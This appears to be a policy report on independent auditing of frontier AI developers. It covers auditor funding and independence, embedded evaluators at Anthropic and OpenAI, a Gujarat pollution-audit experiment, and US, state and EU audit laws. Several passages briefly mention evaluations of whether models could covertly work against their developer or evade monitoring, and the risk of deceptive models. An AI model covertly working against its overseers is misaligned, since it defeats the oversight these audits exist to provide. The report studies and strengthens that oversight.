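Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest even if their organisation has none. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators who once worked for a developer may still own shares they can't sell. If an evaluator holds $1 million in a developer's shares and a bad report cuts the share price by 10%, the evaluator loses $100,000. Others may hope to work for the developer later.

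A ban on all ties between evaluators and developers would exclude many of the few people with the right skills. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Barring evaluators only from auditing developers they have ties to is more practical, although with four developers, a tie to one rules an evaluator out of a quarter of the work.

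| What to check | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income | How much of the auditor's income comes from its largest client, including free computing and other business? | More than 15%, for the whole firm or the unit doing the audit |
| Renewal of access | Who decides whether the auditor can examine the next model? | The developer can refuse without giving a reason |
| Publication rights | Who has the final say over the report, and can the auditor disclose disputed redactions? | The developer must approve the full text |
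| Choice of questions | Who proposed each question, and which ones did the developer reject? | The report lists only the questions the developer accepted |
| Staff equity | Does anyone on the team, or a close relative, own shares or options in the developer? | The auditor doesn't ask, or lets shareholders work on the audit |
| Later employment | Is anyone on the team discussing a job with the developer, and how long must they wait before taking one? | Staff can negotiate a job while working on the audit |

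## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor depends on a developer when the developer chooses it, pays it and controls what it sees. The five arrangements below divide those powers differently.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | The auditor, often only with the developer's approval | Faculty at Anthropic |
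| Donor-funded nonprofit | The nonprofit and the developer, by agreement | Donors | Whatever the developer grants | The nonprofit, after redactions | METR |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | The developer or donors | Closest to an employee's | The evaluator, after redactions | METR at Anthropic, Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers | Voluntary, unless a law requires it | The government | UK AI Security Institute |
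| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through a levy | Set by the fund's rules, if developers accept them | Set by the fund's rules | Koivula and Tlaie's plan |

The rows overlap because embedding determines how close an evaluator is to the company, but not who pays. Donors fund the work METR's staff do inside Anthropic, while Anthropic itself pays for Faculty's evaluators.

### Auditors that the developer hires

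A developer can start this kind of audit quickly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months.

According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

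The most likely failure is that the auditor asks only questions the developer is happy to have answered. Readers can check whether the auditor's reports ever contain a serious criticism that the developer hadn't already made public. If the developer renews the contract year after year and no such criticism appears, the audits probably aren't adding much.

Some of these contracts are closer to consulting. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. thezvi likens the arrangement to contract work and relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders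 little basis for judging their safety.

### A nonprofit that takes no fee

METR takes no money from frontier developers or their employees, so it relies mostly on foundations, individual donors and pooled charitable funds. It also lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office.

This policy has not stopped METR from publishing criticism. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic still kept working with METR, supplying internal data for about 11 weeks from mid-August and giving six METR employees access to its systems in October. That is encouraging, but by October Anthropic had publicly promised to admit outside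 evaluators, and shutting out a well-known critic would have been embarrassing.

The 11-week review also shows how much a developer can withhold without vetoing a report. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say which important evidence it had to leave out.

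Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what caused the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. This argument is reasonable, and it would apply to almost any detailed evidence about how a company speeds up its research. A second auditor could read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it agreed with METR, which would reassure readers without showing rivals how to speed up their own research.

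A donor-funded auditor is most likely to fail by gradually losing access, or by softening its reports to keep it. Outsiders can spot lost access when an auditor reviews one generation of a company's models and publishes nothing on the next. Softened reports are harder to spot, but a growing list of redactions that the auditor no longer disputes would be a warning sign.

### What the pledges of September 2026 produced

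On 12 September, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". By late November both companies had agreements in place.

Anthropic named its first team in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

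| Assessment | Extent | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | OpenAI pre-approves the staff they talk to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
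| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |

Anthropic's terms for METR come closest to the pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

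Few evaluators get those terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after that review.

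OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

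OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Apollo can explain publicly how any limits affected its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule on conversations with staff is more troubling, because Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't see the system's logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what the engineer said. The rule prevents assessors from publishing rumours, but it makes access to records more important.

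thezvi notes another gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A company can give outsiders deep access to one training run and still escape scrutiny of its decisions about which models to release.

The main danger with embedded evaluators is that the label implies more access than the contract gives them. Readers should look for a list of what the team requested and didn't get. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about release decisions. If it doesn't happen, or happens on the same terms as the first pilot, that would suggest OpenAI isn't deepening the relationship as it said it would.

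### What the White House accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to NPR, the companies agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions and values. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

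The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC reports that it leaves open who will fund the evaluators, how much access they will have and how they will report. Any of the first three arrangements could therefore satisfy it. One signatory could hire a consultancy for two weeks, another could let a nonprofit work inside the company for a year, and both could claim to have complied.

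OpenAI describes its November assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord. thezvi points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge and worries that the company is backing away from it. A weak common commitment can do harm if companies start to hold themselves to it instead of to stronger promises they had already made.

### Public institutes

A government can pay for audits without depending on donors or developers. In 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, roughly nine times what METR received in contributions in 2024. The institute can choose which risks to study, and losing a developer's goodwill doesn't reduce its budget.

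But the money doesn't guarantee access, as Anthropic's refusal to submit a model to a British institute showed.

An earlier American arrangement gave developers even more control. The data and testing company Scale AI agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute. Developers could have Scale run the tests on their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government, so they could keep bad results private. Scale argued that the arrangement would spare the government the cost and delay of building its own testing infrastructure.

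The clearest sign that a public institute is failing is the public release of a major model it hasn't tested. An institute can also fail by staying silent, for example because a government that wants AI investment doesn't want to embarrass a developer. Publishing the dates when it received each model and finished testing it would make both problems easier to see, even if the institute had to keep some results secret.

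A public institute can also help fund other auditors, as the UK institute does with METR. This adds capacity without making every auditor a government employee, but when one organisation funds another, their checks on each other's work are less independent than they look.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who appoints and pays auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

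Gujarat already had several of the usual safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

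Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
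- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

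Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

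Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also explain that the parts might need one another, because repeat readings do little good if plants can still reward lenient auditors with more work, and auditors given only a higher fee could keep the money without doing better work.

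### Which parts would work for frontier AI

Of the Gujarat reforms, paying auditors from a central pool should transfer best to frontier AI, because the developer then can't withhold the fee, whatever the auditor is measuring. The fee also has to cover the cost of the work. In Gujarat, the low price of audits was a sign that nobody expected accurate measurements. In frontier AI, giving auditors too little time for testing may be a similar sign.

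Random assignment would help less with so few qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 34 audit firms took part in the second year. If only three teams can assess a frontier developer and a fund draws one at random each year, the same team has a one-in-three chance of returning the next year. The team still has little to gain from being lenient, provided the developer can't influence the draw or reject the result. But a biology specialist can't replace a team that studies deceptive models, so the fund could draw only from auditors with the right skills.

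Repeat checks are harder for AI than for pollution, which has a standard measurement and lets a second team take the same sample at the same place. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Two honest teams could reach different conclusions, as METR's own staff partly did about how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Paying auditors for agreeing with each other would encourage them to give the conventional answer.

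Some parts of an audit are still easy to repeat. In the earlier example of a 200-task audit, running every task five times cost $50,000. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tasks for about $10,000, or about 0.5% of the audit's $2.05 million total cost. It could also check whether the auditor received complete records and tested the right version of the model. The developer would have to keep a copy of that version, which it may have replaced by the time the second team arrives.

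Gujarat also had a regulator that could fine plants, close them or cut off their electricity. Duflo and colleagues think plants polluted less because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. An accurate report on a frontier developer may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. Even a voluntary fund could require developers to respond publicly to each finding, and a legal duty would be the next step.

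Finally, four developers are too few to repeat this experiment. If two were assigned to a new system and two to the old one, the results would reflect differences between the companies more than differences between the systems. Researchers could instead randomly choose which parts of each audit a second team repeats, and test whether auditors are more accurate when they know a check is likely.

### A pooled fund for AI audits

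Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar separation of auditor and client, in which frontier developers would pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors. They suggest that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies.

An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable. Assessors would have to rotate after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie also want sanctions for companies that retaliate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money.

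A levy on annual development costs would treat developers more equally than one on capital spending, because some own data centres while others, including Anthropic, rent much of their computing. At 0.05%, a developer with annual development costs of $20 billion would pay $10 million, and four such developers would pay $40 million. Placing six researchers at each of the four would cost $7 million to $12 million in salaries at METR's advertised rates, so the fund could also pay for computing, repeat checks and new tests.

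The same rate would raise very little from followers. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in about a year, and 0.05% of that is about $70,000. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited audit costs $300,000, so the leaders' contributions would have to cover the difference.

The Gujarat experiment supports having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor. It didn't test a levy, because the money in its central pool was raised for the study rather than collected from the plants. Gujarat's three-year limit also failed to prevent widespread false reporting, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on rotation. Random assignment and repeat checks would be useful additions to Koivula and Tlaie's plan.

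Contributors could still influence the fund through its rules or its board. For example, it might never appoint an assessor that a contributor dislikes, or might drop a contested method soon after a harsh report. The fund could make such influence easier to detect by publishing every objection from a developer and its own reasons for each appointment.

### How a small number of developers affects each choice

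Audits are easier to fund through a levy, and easier to carry out, when there are a few rich developers rather than many small ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four such developers over the same four weeks. According to the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Competition between a few well-known companies can also raise standards. Altman endorsed embedded evaluators soon after Amodei's pledge, and critics can now compare OpenAI's terms with those Anthropic gave METR. If there were only one developer, it could describe any access it gave as the best available.

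The same companies can also keep standards low without colluding. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both sought strict control over publication to protect their secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating with the company over small improvements in access in his last week, weeks after Altman's promise.

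Evaluators can respond by agreeing on their own minimum terms, and several have adopted the AEF-1 standard. The standard didn't get SecureBio enough time with GPT-6 Astra, but it did lead SecureBio to disclose how little time it had received. If the few dozen evaluation organisations refused to work below an agreed minimum, developers would find it harder to replace one that objected. A large consultancy could undermine that agreement by accepting weaker terms.

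A pooled fund would face the same imbalance. If two of four equal contributors left together, the fund would lose half its income. Germany's first technical inspection association, formed after a boiler explosion in 1865, had more than 20 founders, so it would have depended less on any one member. An AI audit fund could keep paying its auditors after a departure by collecting contributions a year in advance and keeping a reserve, but it couldn't make the departing developer give them access.

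## Setting a legal audit duty without shutting out smaller developers

A law can force a developer to give an auditor access, which a voluntary fund cannot do. But a required audit is another fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's budget and could add to the market concentration that makes auditors dependent on a few developers.

### What a required audit costs a small developer

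Suppose a law requires an annual audit that costs $5 million, about ten times the estimate for the most limited kind of audit. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on the audit. For Anthropic, $5 million is about 0.015% of the $33 billion it earned in the first nine months of 2026. If the smaller developer has 40% of its revenue left after paying to serve customers, it has $200 million for research and everything else, and the audit would take 2.5% of that.

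A $5 million audit would raise a leader's fixed cost of $12 billion by 0.04%, which in the entry model is too little to change how many leaders the market can support. The same audit would add 3.5% to MiniMax's annual research compute bill of $141 million. Under the same model, the market could then support about 3% fewer developers of MiniMax's size if margins stay the same. The audit would therefore burden followers more than leaders, although chips and salaries would still be far larger costs for both.

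Exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue spares the smallest firms, but a developer that crosses that threshold immediately has to pay $5 million for an audit. At a 40% margin, it needs another $12.5 million of revenue to cover that cost. Few developers would hold back sales to avoid the audit, since revenue can grow quickly, as Anthropic's did when it rose 14-fold in a year.

No American audit duty has started yet, so nobody has measured what compliance costs, but there is an official estimate of the cost of regulating auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that a state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year running a scheme to enrol AI auditors under an earlier version of the bill. If fees from 100 auditors covered the whole cost, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. METR could afford that, but a university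 team that does one audit a year might not, so the fees could also reduce the number of auditors.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, but only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026.

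The federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

| Law | Who it covers | What the auditor checks | Who can audit | What becomes public | Start |
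|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and over $500 million in revenue the year before | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A summary and a redacted report | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No developer has to take part | Risks and safeguards, if a developer asks | Anyone, but the state will designate qualified organisations | No audit report required | State criteria due by January 2028 |
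| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Not specified | Registered auditors only | A register of auditors | January 2029 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | Systemic risks, for developers that sign the Code | Qualified independent evaluators | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | August 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Above 10²⁶ operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A summary and a redacted report | One year after enactment |
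| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Organisations with a federal licence | A summary and a redacted report | One year after the first suitable licence |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists ten subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer set its own risk thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check of compliance with the framework requirements. If a developer promises to test each model's hacking ability once before release, the auditor can confirm that it ran the test without having to say whether one test was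 enough, so developers that promise little will find it easier to pass the audit.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further. It would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, and it would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is hard to apply because an auditor would have to value the benefits as well as the risk. A very profitable model might also pass with weaker safeguards than a less useful one.

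The two texts also give the government different access to audit findings. Illinois auditors can see unredacted documents, but the state receives the redacted report. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. Officials could also challenge redactions in the public version. This would make it much harder for a developer to hide a bad finding. But both texts still have the developer choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat, and forbid only payments that depend on the result.

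SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard as evidence, although the audit does not settle the case. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, so it puts no direct cost on small developers and gives outsiders no new right to examine large ones.

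Reporting rules can leave out the incidents that auditors most need to examine. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly. SB 315 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act has no such condition.

### Which developers a threshold catches

A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects firms that can't afford an audit, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company's model can do. A developer that gives away a dangerous open-weight model may earn almost nothing from it. The four developers below are hypothetical.

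| Developer | Training operations | Annual revenue | Development spending over three years | SB 315 audit? | FRONTIER Act audit? | EU systemic-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 10²⁷ | $50 billion | $30 billion | Yes | Yes, both kinds | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes, compliance only | Yes |
| Larger company with a modest AI programme | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | $700 million | Yes | No | Yes |
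| Cheap follower | 5 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | $400 million | No | No | Yes |

The last column assumes that each developer offers its model in the EU. The EU duties do not include an annual compliance audit, and the Code's provisions on outside evaluators bind only developers that sign it.

The FRONTIER Act measures spending as well as revenue, so it can cover a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold little. It misses a company that spends little to follow the frontier, even if that company's model can help someone build a biological weapon. Another Illinois bill includes a General Assembly finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

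The Illinois threshold can also be slow to cover a fast-growing company, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in February 2028 first qualifies on 1 January 2029 and then has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Followers are about six months behind the leaders, so a company could match and then surpass today's frontier before the duty applies to it. The FRONTIER Act would check eligibility every month.

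Training compute tracks capability more closely than revenue does, but the relationship changes as methods improve. The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 could have supplied at most about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, which is below the American thresholds. At realistic speeds the total was probably below 10²⁵, which would put V3 below the EU's threshold too. A company can also save compute by training its model on a rival's answers, and none of the American definitions counts the rival's compute toward the company's total.

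Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a developer could reproduce the skill 16 months later with 10²⁶ operations and stay outside both American laws. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. The department must take efficiency gains into account, even though they are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold and can designate a model that falls below it.

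A capability threshold would target the danger directly, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the duty applies. A cheap screening test would reduce this problem. In the earlier example of a 200-task audit, running the tasks cost $50,000, or 0.25% of the cheap follower's annual revenue. Every developer above a low compute threshold could have its models screened, and only those whose models showed dangerous abilities would need the full audit. A public institute should run the screening test or at least repeat part of it, since a developer could avoid the audit by testing its model badly.

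For an open-weight model, a screening test also needs to come before release, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

Some duties in these laws apply whatever a developer's revenue. Illinois requires anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require the same and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend such a model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But without an audit, the government would have to learn about the danger from the developer, a member of the public or the harm itself.

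### One audit for several jurisdictions

If three jurisdictions each required their own $5 million audit, the developer earning $500 million would pay $15 million, or 3% of its revenue. If they accepted one core audit and two supplements at $500,000 each, it would pay $6 million, or 1.2%. Anthropic would also save $9 million, but that would be a negligible share of its revenue.

A developer can comply with Illinois's SB 315 by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that law requires independent audits at least as strict. No such federal law exists yet, and the provision doesn't extend to foreign rules, so work done for the EU's Code wouldn't count. A separate Illinois bill would have let developers meet its safety-protocol requirement by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements. California's SB 813 requires the state's agency to accept audits prepared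 for similar rules where practicable.

The FRONTIER Act would remove duplication within the United States by overriding the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. Overriding them would suit developers that want one set of rules, but it would also end the Illinois audit for the larger company in the table above, which spends too little on AI to be covered by the federal bill.

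When governments share an audit, a mistake by the audit team misleads every government that relies on its report. Some of the savings from sharing could pay for a second team to repeat part of the work.

Mutual recognition makes a lower threshold more affordable, since each newly covered developer would pay for only one audit. It does not help find a low-cost follower that falls outside every law.

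### Paying for smaller developers' audits

A government could cap a developer's audit bill at, say, 0.1% of its revenue. The developer earning $500 million would pay $500,000, and the public would pay the other $4.5 million. Ten such audits would cost the public $45 million a year, slightly more than the $40 million that a 0.05% levy on four leaders' development costs would raise. The cheap follower would pay only $20,000, so cost would no longer be a good reason to exempt it.

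A government that subsidizes audits also needs control over who does them. If the developer still picked the auditor, taxpayers could end up paying for a lenient one. A subsidy also won't persuade a developer with something to hide to accept an audit that the law doesn't require.

SB 315 charges developers instead of helping them. Each large developer must pay its "pro rata share" of what the state spends on running the law, but the text doesn't specify how to calculate that share. If the state spent $2 million a year and divided it equally among eight developers, each would pay $250,000, or 0.05% of revenue for one earning $500 million. Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue would shift nearly all of it to the biggest companies.

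### The claim that audit rules entrench incumbents

Critics of regulation often argue that it protects leading companies, and an audit duty could do so in several ways. The direct cost is a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Leading developers can also spare more staff to help write the standards. SB 813, for instance, requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The bill lists start-ups among the groups the agency should consult, but a company of 30 people can't easily send an engineer to months of meetings.

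A shortage of auditors could hurt smaller developers more than the price of an audit does. If every covered developer needs an audit in the same year, the leading developers can outbid smaller ones for the best teams. If bidding doubled the price to $10 million, the developer earning $500 million would pay 2% of its revenue, while Anthropic would still pay a negligible share. A small developer might also be unable to find an auditor and break the law through no fault of its own.

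The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small firms. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and not start-ups, according to Jay Obernolte's office. The figures broadly support him. Three years of research compute at the last reported rates would cost MiniMax about $420 million and Z.ai about $650 million. Both amounts are below the $1 billion threshold, although salaries and rising budgets could push the companies over it.

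The sponsors also reduced the burden on developers in the lower tier. According to Lori Trahan's office, their June draft would have had federally licensed organisations audit every large frontier developer and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The July bill reserves those audits for very large developers and lets the others hire any competent auditor for a simpler compliance check.

An audit might help a developer that trails the leaders compete. An independent report could reassure companies that avoid open-weight models because of data security concerns. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments put audit requirements into their purchasing rules, which would give small developers that pass an audit a way to win contracts. This benefit is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that customers will pay more for an audited model.

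The argument that audits entrench large developers is weak against an annual audit with a sensible threshold. A newcomer that has to spend $12 billion a year to reach the frontier will not give up because an audit adds $5 million. The argument would be stronger against a rule that required approval before each release, because a small developer with one product can't earn money from older models while it waits. Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act makes a routine audit a condition of release.

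Developers may skip audits if the penalties are too small. SB 315 limits the fine for skipping an audit to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At $5 million per audit, a developer could save money by paying the fine, unless the state also penalised it for failing to publish a report. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day, or up to $365 million for a year's delay.

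### Whether there will be enough auditors

The number of auditors Illinois needs by 2028 depends on how thorough the audits are. Suppose the law covers eight developers. If each audit takes four people six months, the eight audits need 16 person-years of work, about a third of what METR's staff could do in a year. That seems achievable. If each audit takes six people a full year, the eight audits need 48 people, roughly METR's entire staff, which would leave nobody to do METR's existing work.

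Illinois has made the duty easier to meet by setting a loose standard for auditors. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring a few specialists. Such firms have plenty of staff who can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the firms would struggle to judge whether those procedures would stop a deceptive model. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise" and propose a nonprofit that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

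California's rules may arrive too late to help. The state has until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin, to publish criteria for designating qualified organisations under SB 813. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that California has until 1 January 2029 to open its register of auditors, and that unregistered auditors will be banned from doing covered audits from the same day. If the state waits until the deadline, auditors will have to register that day or stop doing covered audits. Opening the register six months earlier would avoid this.

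The FRONTIER Act only partly takes the shortage into account. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. The deadline then applies to every developer that already counts as very large, even if that IVO can serve only one of them. If a new Congress passed the same text on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence followed in July 2028, every very large developer would need an IVO by July 2029.

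Two other parts of the bill could draw more auditors into the market. An IVO could subcontract specialised work, so a small team that studies biological risks could take part without being able to audit a whole company. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess, except where someone proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This immunity could make them more willing to accept the riskiest clients, but also less careful. The threat of losing a licence would have to keep them careful, and a government with only two or three IVOs might hesitate to revoke a licence.

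The bill would require an annual federal report on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and what keeps others from entering the market. Congress could use the report to stagger the deadlines, so that the companies with the most capable models get the available auditors first. For smaller developers, Congress could follow the EU's Code, which excuses a signatory that has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. A developer claiming that excuse should have to publish whom it approached and what terms it offered, because otherwise it could avoid an audit by offering terms that no good auditor would accept.
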